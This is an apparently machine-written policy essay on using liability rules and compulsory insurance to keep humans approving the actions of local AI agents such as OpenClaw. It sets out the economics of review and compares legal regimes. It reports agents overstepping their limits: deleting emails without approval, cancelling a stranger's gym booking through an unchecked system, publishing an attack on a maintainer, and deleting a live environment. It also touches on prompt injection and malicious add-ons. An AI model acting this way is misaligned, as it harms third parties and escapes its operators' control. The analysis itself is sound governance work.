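# Liability and Compulsory Insurance as Deterrents to Unsupervised Automation with Local AI Agents

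## Local agents, human sign-off and the liability proposal

Liability law makes people who harm others pay for the harm, and compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that they can. A proposal in AI governance would use both to discourage people from running AI agents on private hardware and letting them act without human approval. Anyone who set such an agent to work would owe compensation for any harm it caused and would have to carry insurance against that liability. If compensation and premiums were high enough, keeping a person in charge would cost less than removing one, so operators would have a financial reason to keep one.

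Liability and compulsory insurance are familiar legal tools (drivers in most countries must insure against injuring other people), but automation with AI agents is a new activity. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions as well as to produce text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots, which write something useful on request, and agents to autopilots, which plan a task and carry it out with limited human involvement. A local agent runs on hardware its user controls. The operator is the person or firm that sets the agent to work and benefits from it. The developer trains and releases the underlying model, and may never know that the operator exists.

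### OpenClaw, and where the model runs

The best-known local agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger introduced in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became popular in late January 2026. According to the actuary Li in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, it gained 80,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days and had more than 260,000 by March.

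*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A program called the gateway runs continuously on the user's machine and receives messages from WhatsApp, Slack and similar channels. For each message, OpenClaw combines the new text with the session history into a prompt and passes it to a language model. If the model's output contains a tool request, OpenClaw executes it, and the result shapes the next step. The tools give access to files, web browsers and messaging accounts. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the gateway also holds the user's credentials, so the agent can act in the user's name wherever the user has an account.

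Calling an agent "local" tends to obscure where its model runs. Commonly, the gateway runs on the operator's own computer but sends every prompt to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose servers run the model. That company is a kind of outside check, since it can filter or log prompts, refuse requests or close the account.

A fully local system replaces the hosted model with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to download, change and run. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Willison (2026) noted on its release in August, is a recent example. With such a system, no provider stands between the operator and the action. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that these models "skip provider-side filters". The only outside checks left are those of the bank, email service or website on which the agent acts. It can still record and block what arrives, though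 it may see only unusual activity on a customer's account.

Running agents fully locally is still mostly for enthusiasts. The same OpenClaw guide recommends about $30,000 of hardware for comfortable use, though it says a single 24-gigabyte graphics card can handle lighter work slowly. It also warns that small or heavily compressed models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which text that the agent reads, such as an incoming email, contains instructions that the model then follows. The cheapest fully local set-up therefore has the fewest outside checks and the model most vulnerable to this attack. Many operators will use both local and hosted models, since OpenClaw advises people who run local models to keep hosted ones configured as a fallback. A provider can monitor such an agent only when it uses a hosted model.

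### Human sign-off as a setting

Human sign-off means that a person approves an agent's action before it takes effect. Unsupervised automation is operation without it. In OpenClaw the difference comes down to configuration. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes for commands that the agent wants to run on the host computer:

- `deny` blocks them all.
- `allowlist` runs only commands that the operator has listed in advance.
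- `ask` stops for a person whenever a command is not on the list.
- `auto` sends unlisted commands to an automated reviewer first, with a person as the fallback.
- `full` runs everything without a prompt.

The `auto` mode is hard to classify because commands are reviewed, but often not by a human. Much of what it handles is therefore unsupervised automation in the sense used here.

By default, OpenClaw runs commands for a single trusted operator without approval prompts. Its *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". An operator who wants sign-off has to switch it on, and that setting is stored in a file on the operator's own machine, where no regulator or insurer would ordinarily see it.

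Firms have been warier than hobbyists. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, concedes on the project's own blog that deployment of persistent agents "remains limited" and that IT departments in most organisations ban such platforms by default. Lin was announcing a product meant to solve this problem and so had some reason to emphasise it, but the admission does not flatter the project. Public excitement has also cooled since a peak in March 2026, as Franzen (2026) observed in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, when the project added stronger approval controls and auditing at the end of August. Users still have a reason to switch approval prompts off, though, because an agent that answers messages overnight is useful precisely because nobody has to be awake.

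### Who lost what

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent on her Mac mini to look through her personal inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting emails anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* attributes the failure to "compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds the limit, the software compresses the older part and loses detail. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction was lost. She twice ordered the agent to stop, then ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were deleted.

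Yue asked for human sign-off in the chat, so the requirement lasted only as long as the model retained it. In an approval mode, software outside the model holds the command until a person answers. Anyone who wants to reward supervision will have to distinguish a chat instruction from an approval mode.

A few weeks earlier, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave iMessage access to an OpenClaw agent he had set up to send him a news digest every morning. By his account in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. There is no report of lost money or a legal claim.

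These events differ for the purposes of liability. Yue chose the agent, gave it access to her inbox and bore the result herself. She already had every reason to be careful, so a rule that makes operators compensate other people would have changed nothing for her. Boyd's experiment affected his wife and his contacts, who had no say in it. Economists call harm that one person's choice imposes on others an externality, and liability is meant to make the person who caused it pay. Boyd would owe very little, since a burst of stray texts irritates each recipient for only a minute.

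A case from August 2026 has a clearer victim, though the loss was small. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) relays the story of Andrew, an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person in first place. Willison recorded that the agent was running Opus 4.6, a hosted Anthropic model. A provider was therefore in a position to intervene, but the cancellation still went through.

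### How a damages claim works, and how insurance pays it

Suppose an accountant runs a local agent with its approval prompts turned off. While tidying shared folders, the agent erases a client's order records, and the client spends $40,000 rebuilding them.

To recover the money in court, the client must first show that the accountant had a legal duty to avoid this kind of harm. Professionals owe their clients such a duty, but it is more debatable whether the accountant owes one to a stranger whose files the agent happened to reach. The client must then prove causation, meaning that the records would have survived if not for what the agent did. The loss must also be of a kind that courts compensate. Physical injury and damaged property almost always qualify, while wasted time, annoyance and purely financial loss often do not, or qualify only within limits. Whether the client must also prove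 carelessness depends on the liability rule, which differs between legal systems.

Causation is harder to establish with agents than with most machines. Li notes that it was not straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done in the Yue incident and why, because the audit trail is limited and the same input can produce different behaviour. Outsiders may also have contributed to the harm an agent causes. Li reports that by February 2026 a review of the marketplace for OpenClaw's add-on "skills" had found 341 confirmed malicious exploits, which compromised more than 9,000 installations. An operator whose agent ran one of these would naturally blame the attacker.

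If the client wins, the court issues a judgment, which is only an enforceable debt. An accountant with $5,000 and no insurance will pay at most $5,000. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Most disputes settle before trial, but the settlement still depends on what a court would probably award and what the defendant could pay.

Before anything goes wrong, all this amounts to an expected liability for the operator, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. If the accountant has a one-in-200 chance each year of owing $40,000, the expected liability is $200 a year, which the accountant can compare with the price of a reviewer's time.

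Liability insurance pays most of the debt. In return for a premium, the insurer agrees to pay what the accountant comes to owe other people, up to a limit and usually after a deductible. With a $5,000 deductible, the client in the example receives $5,000 from the accountant and $35,000 from the insurer. The policy does not cover the accountant's own lost files; Yue would have needed a different kind of insurance. Insurers set the premium from the claims they expect from similar customers, plus expenses and profit, so the operator pays a known amount now instead of an uncertain amount later.

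Insurance can also weaken the incentive that liability creates. People may take less care when an insurer bears most of the loss, an effect economists call moral hazard. Deductibles, exclusions and lower premiums for customers who take precautions help counter this effect. Where insurance is compulsory, operators cannot legally carry out the activity without it.

### Why the bill goes to the operator

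An agent cannot pay because it owns nothing. Li treats it as beyond serious dispute that no jurisdiction recognises AI agents as legal persons and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Li relies on the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, responsibility falls on the principal, the human or company on whose behalf the agent acts. Attributing an act to the principal does not make the act wrongful.

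It also leaves open which human should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* names four candidates (the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task) and adds that open models make it even harder to divide liability among them. Courts have been willing to consider holding parties other than the operator liable. In 2024, in a case that Li cites, a California court let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which supplied AI screening software to employers, on the basis that vendor and employer could both be directly liable. Making the operator pay is therefore a choice in the proposal that existing law does not require.

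There is a good case for holding the operator of a local agent liable. The operator decides which accounts the agent can reach, whether approval prompts are on and when it runs. If the agent is fully local, there is no provider to share the blame, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies. Steinberger seems to agree. He told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that the main security breaches come from users who do not read the guidelines, and that the project is for technically skilled people who understand the risk. As a developer, he has an interest in placing responsibility on users, and the project shipped with the prompts off. Still, once it has shipped, only the operator can turn them on.

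There is also a moral argument for making operators answer for their agents, because an operator who is liable cannot excuse harm by blaming the algorithm. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, used the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that make this excuse.

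### The chain of conditions

An operator who drops human sign-off saves the reviewer's time. The proposal attaches a price to dropping it, in the hope that operators will keep the reviewer and that less harm will follow. For that to work, six things have to be true:

1. The harm is compensable, meaning that a court would award money for it.
2. The victim can find the operator and connect the agent's act to them.
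3. The victim, or someone acting for the victim, sues or credibly threatens to.
4. The operator can pay, out of their own assets or through insurance.
5. The insurer prices supervision, so that an operator who keeps human sign-off pays less than one who does not.
6. Supervision prevents harm, because the person approving actions stops the damaging ones.

Each condition that can fail further weakens the incentive to supervise. Suppose, for illustration, that compensability, identification, a lawsuit and the ability to pay each held half the time, independently of one another. Victims would then recover for one-sixteenth of the harm, and operators without insurance would bear only that fraction of its cost. The proposal also depends on supervision reducing harm. If it didn't, even a perfect price signal would only lead operators to pay people to approve agents' actions without making them safer.

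Each link needs its own evidence, so the following sections test them one at a time, starting with how an operator would calculate whether a reviewer is worth the money.

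## When expected liability exceeds the cost of human review

An operator who owes compensation for an agent's mistakes can pay a reviewer to catch some of them, or skip the review and pay for more of them later. Comparing the two takes six quantities:

- *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, including any delay.
- *p*₀ is the chance that the action harms someone if nobody reviews it.
- *p*₁ is the chance that it harms someone despite review.
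- *H* is the size of the harm in money.
- *A* is the most that the operator can pay.
- *q* is the chance that, once harm has happened, someone makes the operator pay.

A victim can collect no more than the harm and no more than the operator has, so each successful claim costs the operator the smaller of the two, written min(*H*, *A*). Without review, the expected liability for one action is *q* × *p*₀ × min(*H*, *A*). With review, the operator spends *c* and still faces *q* × *p*₁ × min(*H*, *A*). Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

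*c* < *q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) min(*H*, *A*)

The right-hand side is the expected liability that review removes. The condition assumes that the operator cares only about average costs and loses nothing personally when the agent errs. If an error also causes the operator a direct loss *S*, such as Summer Yue's deleted emails, the right-hand side becomes (*p*₀ − *p*₁)(*S* + *q* min(*H*, *A*)). *S* is not discounted because the operator bears it whether or not anyone sues. The condition also assumes that *q* is the same with and without review, but under fault-based rules a reviewed action may be easier to defend in court, as discussed in the next section.

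### An agent that makes payments

In this example with invented numbers, a firm's agent makes 10,000 payments a month, and a person can check each one for $2. Checking reduces the error rate from one payment in 5,000 to one in 20,000. Each wrong payment costs a third party $30,000.

Without review, the agent makes an average of two such errors a month, which cost strangers $60,000. If someone checks every payment, the average falls to half an error a month, or $15,000. Review costs the firm $20,000 a month and prevents $45,000 of harm. If the firm pays for all the harm it causes, review saves it $25,000 a month. Per payment, review costs $2 and reduces expected liability by $4.50.

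That margin is easy to lose. If victims make the firm pay for fewer than about 44% of its errors, review reduces the firm's liability by less than the $20,000 it costs. If every victim sues and wins but can collect only $10,000, review saves the firm 1.5 × $10,000, or $15,000, which is also less than it costs. And if a better model cuts both error rates tenfold, the same $20,000 of review prevents only $4,500 of harm.

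Milder shortfalls can have the same effect together, even if neither would alone. If the firm pays for only 60% of its errors, review still removes $27,000 of liability. If victims can collect at most $20,000 each, review removes $30,000. When both limits apply, review removes only $18,000, which is less than it costs, so the firm drops the reviewer.

### Hand's formula and the cheapest cost avoider

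This condition is close to a test that American lawyers know from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that omitting a precaution is negligent when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. For an operator, *B* is the cost of review and *PL* is the expected harm that review would prevent, (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H*. In the payments example, review costs $2 and prevents $4.50 in expected harm, so a firm that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's test.

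Hand's formula contains neither *q* nor *A*. A court considers what a careful operator would have done, while the operator considers what skipping review will cost it. This separates two kinds of failure in the example. When error rates fall tenfold, review costs $2 and prevents 45 cents of harm, so dropping it makes sense for everyone and Hand's test would not require it. When *q* is low or the firm is short of money, review still prevents more harm than it costs, but the firm would be paying to protect strangers. Only the second kind is a reason to strengthen enforcement or require insurance.

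Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply, instead of asking whether someone was careless. In the example, the stranger can do nothing in advance and the firm can prevent $45,000 of harm for $20,000, so the firm is the obvious candidate. But if the firm's bank could catch the same errors by automatically matching names to account numbers, at 10 cents a payment, or $1,000 a month, the bank would be the cheapest cost avoider.

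The firm might also have cheaper precautions of its own. It could cap the size of payments, or hold each one for a day so that someone can cancel it. Liability gives the firm a reason to take any precaution that reduces harm at low cost, and having a person approve each action is only one option.

### Reviewing only the risky payments

The firm can spend less by reviewing fewer payments. Suppose it can identify the riskiest tenth, perhaps because they are large or go to new recipients, and that checking only these catches 60% of the errors that full review would catch. Each month, review would then cost $2,000 and prevent 0.9 errors, or $27,000 of harm.

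| Situation | Liability removed by reviewing everything (cost $20,000) | Net gain | Liability removed by reviewing the riskiest tenth (cost $2,000) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for all harm | $45,000 | $25,000 | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Firm pays for 40% of errors | $18,000 | −$2,000 | $10,800 | $8,800 |
| Victims collect at most $10,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| Errors are ten times rarer | $4,500 | −$15,500 | $2,700 | $700 |

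Under full liability, reviewing every payment and reviewing selectively cost the firm the same, because reviewing the other 9,000 payments costs another $18,000 and prevents another 0.6 errors, or $18,000 of harm. If the firm has to pay for any less than the full harm, selective review is cheaper. Selective review is also worthwhile in every row of the table, and with the original error rates it remains so until the firm pays for fewer than about 7% of its errors.

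The tie depends on the chosen numbers, but the firm's preference for selective review is less sensitive to them. Suppose the riskiest tenth contains only 40% of the avoidable errors. Counting all the harm, universal review now has the larger net benefit, $25,000 against $16,000 for selective review. A firm that expects to pay for half its errors would still choose selective review, which nets it $7,000 against $2,500 for universal review. Imperfect liability can therefore lead an operator to keep a reviewer but have them review too little.

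In the example, the best response to the incentive leaves nine payments in ten with no human sign-off. That may be a good result if the aim is to reduce harm, but liability has mostly failed if the aim is for people to make the decisions.

Selective review also needs a way to tell which actions are risky. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derived a rule for an agent that can either act or pass a decision to a person. If a person's time costs *c*ₗ and a wrong action costs *c*w, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*w. If review costs $2 in labour and an error costs $30,000, the agent should escalate any payment with more than a 1-in-15,000 chance of being wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume the person is always right. If the reviewer misses a quarter of the errors, as in the payments example, the cut-off rises to 1 in 11,250.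 If the operator also expects to pay for only half the errors, it rises to 1 in 5,625.

Current evidence does not suggest that an agent's own confidence is precise enough for this. A payments agent would have to distinguish a risk of about 1 in 800 from one of about 1 in 11,000. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, using records of real human decisions. The models were right about 75% to 80% of the time on average, and they overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, with one small model doing so by as much as 41 percentage points. Some models tended to act even when they were barely more accurate than chance, while others escalated most decisions even when they were very likely to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted how readily a model escalated.

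Training helped with part of the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model to work through the cost comparison explicitly, and it then made the right choice essentially every time, including on a dataset it had not seen in training. But the prompt gave the model an accuracy figure for each type of case. When they removed that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A model can learn to apply the rule, but someone has to supply reliable error rates.

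An operator can use outside rules to sort actions instead of relying on the agent's confidence. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored each action in an agent's log on features such as whether it was reversible and how many files or records it touched. They applied a version of the operator's condition, calling for review only when the expected reduction in claims exceeded the cost of review. On 1,000 logs from coding agents, this policy reviewed 18.8% of runs and cut the average loss in the worst 5% to about $3,100. Reviewing every run that used a dangerous type of tool covered 25.7% of runs and left that average at about $5,000. A panel of AI reviewers also brought it down to about $3,100 but flagged 51.3% of runs. The logs are real, but Xu and colleagues assigned the dollar losses by rule because no insurer has yet published claims data for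 such agents, so the ranking of the policies is more credible than the amounts.

The industry also seems to be moving toward selective human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approving every action is already becoming difficult to sustain. It cites Microsoft's submission to a US government consultation, which argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. It also describes OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

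### What a review costs

A $2 review is cheap compared with the best recent measurements of what professional review costs. These come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a set of work tasks that OpenAI built with experts from 44 occupations. *GDPval* values experts' time at the median wage for their occupation. On the 220 tasks analysed, doing the work took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361, and assessing a model's version took another expert 109 minutes, worth $86. At that rate, $2 buys about two and a half minutes of review.

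GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody reviewed its output, which implies about 76 cents a task. When an expert reviewed each result and redid the unsatisfactory ones, it was only 1.18 times cheaper, or 1.63 times if the expert could keep asking for new attempts. Even a perfect model, with no work to redo, would be only about four times cheaper than the expert, because each task would still need an $86 review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that review alone also limits GPT-5's speed-up on these tasks to about 3.6 times.

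GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that review gets faster with practice, so $86 may be too high for a routine check. It still gives a sense of how large the liability would have to be to justify review. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so this amounts to just under 2% of all its outputs. Catching every such output would by itself justify an $86 review fee if each one would otherwise cost the operator more than about $4,700 in damages. Damages seem likely to exceed that amount in medical or financial work, but not for most slide decks.

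Xu and colleagues showed the role of the stakes by assuming, rather than measuring, different review costs for four kinds of customer. The last column here divides the exposed assets by the review cost. For an operator who would bear the full loss, this shows how much review must reduce the chance of losing everything to be worth its cost.

| Customer | Exposed assets | Cost of one review | Reduction in risk at which review pays |
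|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tasks | $2,000 | $20 | 1 in 100 |
| Customer support | $12,000 | $45 | 1 in 267 |
| Coding | $35,000 | $80 | 1 in 438 |
| Financial operations | $250,000 | $220 | 1 in 1,136 |

Financial review costs eleven times as much as read-only review, but it is worth its cost at a much smaller reduction in risk because the assets at stake are 125 times as large. This holds only if the operator can pay $250,000 in damages. An operator with only $2,000 would still pay the full fee for financial review, but its liability would in practice be limited to $2,000, the same as in the read-only case.

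The operator pays for agent work with or without review, so the price of that work affects the operator's condition only indirectly. If cheaper agents lead a firm to make ten times as many payments, the cost of review and the liability that review removes both grow tenfold, and the comparison for each payment stays the same. But the firm now needs ten times as many reviewers, and it may not find them at the old wage.

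*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this imbalance. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it depends on an expert's wage, the expert's experience and how long the outcome takes to appear, so it falls much more slowly and can even rise. They argue that automating junior work will worsen the imbalance, because people gain the expertise to check work by doing junior work. A firm in the model verifies a task only if doing so costs less than some budget. If verification costs more, deploying the agent unverified becomes privately rational. Under the operator's condition, that budget can be read as the liability that verification removes, so a stronger liability rule would raise it. The paper offers theory rather than wage data, but its account fits the GDPval figures, in which an hour or two of human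 attention costs about a hundred times as much as the work under review.

Operators can make an agent's work easier to check, for instance by having it link every figure to a source or show what it changed. In Lijo's model of checking, this reduces both missed errors and the total cost. A more accurate AI model mainly saves time, since a sensible checker checks less when drafts are better.

Lijo's model also accounts for how thoroughly people review, which the simple condition leaves out. In its worked example, a checker takes an average of five minutes to find a defect and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed defect later takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI model gets more than about 0.85% of drafts wrong. Above that rate, the best policy is to check until about 0.85% of drafts still go out with a defect, however often the AI model errs. Lijo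 counts the full 600 minutes regardless of who loses them. By the same formula, an operator who expected to bear only half would stop checking sooner and let through about 1.7%. Weak enforcement can therefore double the number of errors even among operators who keep their reviewers, and a rule that required only human sign-off would not detect the increase.

### How often agents go wrong

As models improve, *p*₀ falls and human review removes less liability. On the GDPval tasks, for example, the win rate against human experts rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5. Operators therefore have more reason to drop sign-off for routine actions, and this will often be the right decision.

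Benchmark accuracy can overstate an agent's reliability, though. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They measured, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with a rephrased instruction and can predict when it is likely to fail. An agent that succeeds on exactly half its attempts at a task scores zero for consistency, while one that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. An operator can plan around predictable failure by keeping the agent away from those tasks, but unpredictable failure makes selective review hard. These scores do not measure the rate of harm to strangers, so an operator cannot use them directly as *p*₀ in the condition.

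The potential harm appears to be growing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that capability is outpacing reliability and that the worst incidents have become more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the risk looking serious. According to the report, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur and give the reviewer more to read. At one error in 5,000 steps, a task of 200 steps has about a 4% chance of containing at least one error.

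The more that harm concentrates in rare, large accidents, the more the incentive to review depends on the operator's wealth or insurance. In the payments example, making errors ten times rarer cut the harm that review prevents from $45,000 to $4,500. If each remaining error did $300,000 of damage instead of $30,000, the figure would return to $45,000 and universal review would again be worth its cost. But the firm would have this incentive only if it could pay claims of that size. If it had only $30,000 available, review would still save it just $4,500.

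Operators also have to rely on their own estimate of the error rate, and confirming a very low rate is expensive. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85% takes 352 audited drafts without a single defect. For the payments firm, if it is fully liable and a reviewer always catches three-quarters of the errors, universal review costs more than it saves once the agent errs less than once in 11,250 payments. Demonstrating that rate would take about 34,000 checked payments with no errors, or more than three months of universal review at a cost of about $67,000. A firm that stops universal review sooner is relying on a benchmark, a vendor's assurance or an error-free run that could be luck.

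Underestimating an AI's error rate can do real damage. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer was given AI-written briefs, each with nine figures to check against company filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs and does not show how people would behave, but operators also rely on an estimated error rate when they choose approval settings.

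### Amazon's return to review

Amazon is the clearest reported example of a firm that tightened human review after failures involving AI tools, though it disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, a service that lets Amazon's cloud customers view their spending was down for about 13 hours in one mainland China region, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It also called the disruption very limited. Still, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

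The reports from March 2026 concern Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

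Based on other reports, Amazon probably did add some review, whether or not it singled out AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment.

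If these reports are right, they support the operator's condition when the operator bears the loss. An outage at the checkout immediately costs Amazon sales, so *S* is large without anyone having to sue. The reports are not evidence that Amazon, or anyone else, would have done the same if the losses had fallen on strangers. The extra review also took more of the remaining engineers' time, after Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. Amazon seems to have rationed that time much as the payments firm would, since the reported reset applied to 335 critical systems whose failure would directly affect shoppers.

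## Strict, presumed and fault-based liability for automated operation

Amazon had its own reasons to bring reviewers back, since a checkout outage immediately costs it sales. An operator whose agent harms strangers bears the loss only if the law shifts it back to the operator. The previous section called the probability of this *q* and assumed it was the same with and without review. In practice, *q* depends heavily on the liability rule, and under a fault-based rule an operator who reviews may not have to pay at all.

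### Negligence and the burden of proof

Under negligence, the victim must prove that the operator took too little care and that proper care would have prevented the harm. The first is fairly easy to prove in the payments example, because a firm that skips review fails Hand's test. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive, so the firm could still be liable even if it showed that hardly anyone reviews every action and that OpenClaw ships with its approval prompts off. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

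The second point can prevent victims from recovering even when the firm was plainly careless. Civil courts usually require victims to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. A reviewer who catches three errors in four would probably have caught the one that hurt any particular victim, so each victim can recover in full. If a reviewer would catch only 40% of errors, review would still prevent $24,000 of harm a month at a cost of $20,000, so skipping it would still be negligent by Hand's test. But no victim could show that a reviewer would probably have caught the error that hurt them, and the firm may owe nothing.

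Operators are easier to sue than developers. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that under current law AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have helped. Such precautions are hard to name for training a model, but an obvious one for running an agent is to have a person review its actions first.

A victim might also try to treat the operator as the agent's employer. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for their employees' wrongs even if they were careful themselves. But the doctrine applies only when the employee has committed a tort, or civil wrong, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and software has no legal duties to breach. According to the University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, an agent might therefore do something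 criminal by human standards without anyone being liable. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports Weil's remark, adds that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

One way to fill this gap is to ask whether the agent was still doing what its user had authorised. Yao (2026) applies this approach to several incidents in *Acting with AI*. In one, from February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent in an OpenClaw-style set-up, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and did not read the post before it appeared. Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find where an agent left its authorised task. When an agent has drifted from any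 plan the user endorsed, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", whose employer is normally not liable, and turns to strict product liability instead.

If courts followed that analogy closely, operators would have a weaker incentive to supervise local agents. An operator who rarely checked what an agent was doing could more easily claim that it had drifted, and victims would have to seek compensation from the developer of a model that anyone can download and change.

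### When the operator must disprove fault

Under presumed liability, the victim has to show only that the agent was involved in the harm. The operator then pays unless it can show that it took proper care or that the harm would have happened even with proper care. A legislature can presume fault, causation or both.

The presumption of fault matters most when nobody can establish what happened, as will often be the case with a local agent, whose logs are on the operator's own machine. Suppose the payments firm reviews nothing. Victims can prove fault for a quarter of its errors, and the firm persuades the court, rightly or wrongly, that it was careful in another quarter. The evidence is too thin to decide the remaining half. Under negligence, the firm pays for a quarter of the $60,000 in monthly harm, or $15,000, which is less than the $20,000 cost of review. Under presumed fault, it also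 pays for the undecided half, which brings the total to $45,000 and makes review the cheaper choice.

This rule gives operators a reason to keep good logs, since missing records now count against them. However, the most natural evidence of care is a record that someone approved each action, and an operator can easily produce that record without taking much care.

### Strict liability and the amount of automation

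Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the agent caused a loss that the law compensates. The operator can dispute causation or the size of the loss, or argue that the victim was partly to blame, but it cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, is the classic comparison of the two rules. It distinguishes how carefully people carry out an activity from how much of it they do. If courts set the standard of care correctly, both rules lead people to take the right amount of care. But under negligence, someone who meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they tend to do too much of the activity. Strict liability makes people pay for those accidents too, which leads them to do less of it.

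In the payments firm example, each payment costs $2 to check under full review and still causes an average of $1.50 in harm. Suppose the firm could send more payments through the agent, perhaps by paying small suppliers weekly instead of monthly, and would gain $3 from each one. Under negligence, it makes $1 on every extra payment, because it has taken proper care and owes nothing for the remaining errors. But including the harm, each extra payment costs $3.50, more than the $3 gained. Only strict liability gives the firm a reason not to send the extra payments, because it makes the firm pay for that harm.

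In a negligence case, a court could in principle ask whether the firm should have automated so much. Courts seldom do, because they would need to know what every payment was worth to the firm. Negligence liability can therefore make operators supervise their agents, but it does little to reduce how much they use them, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to restrain automation itself.

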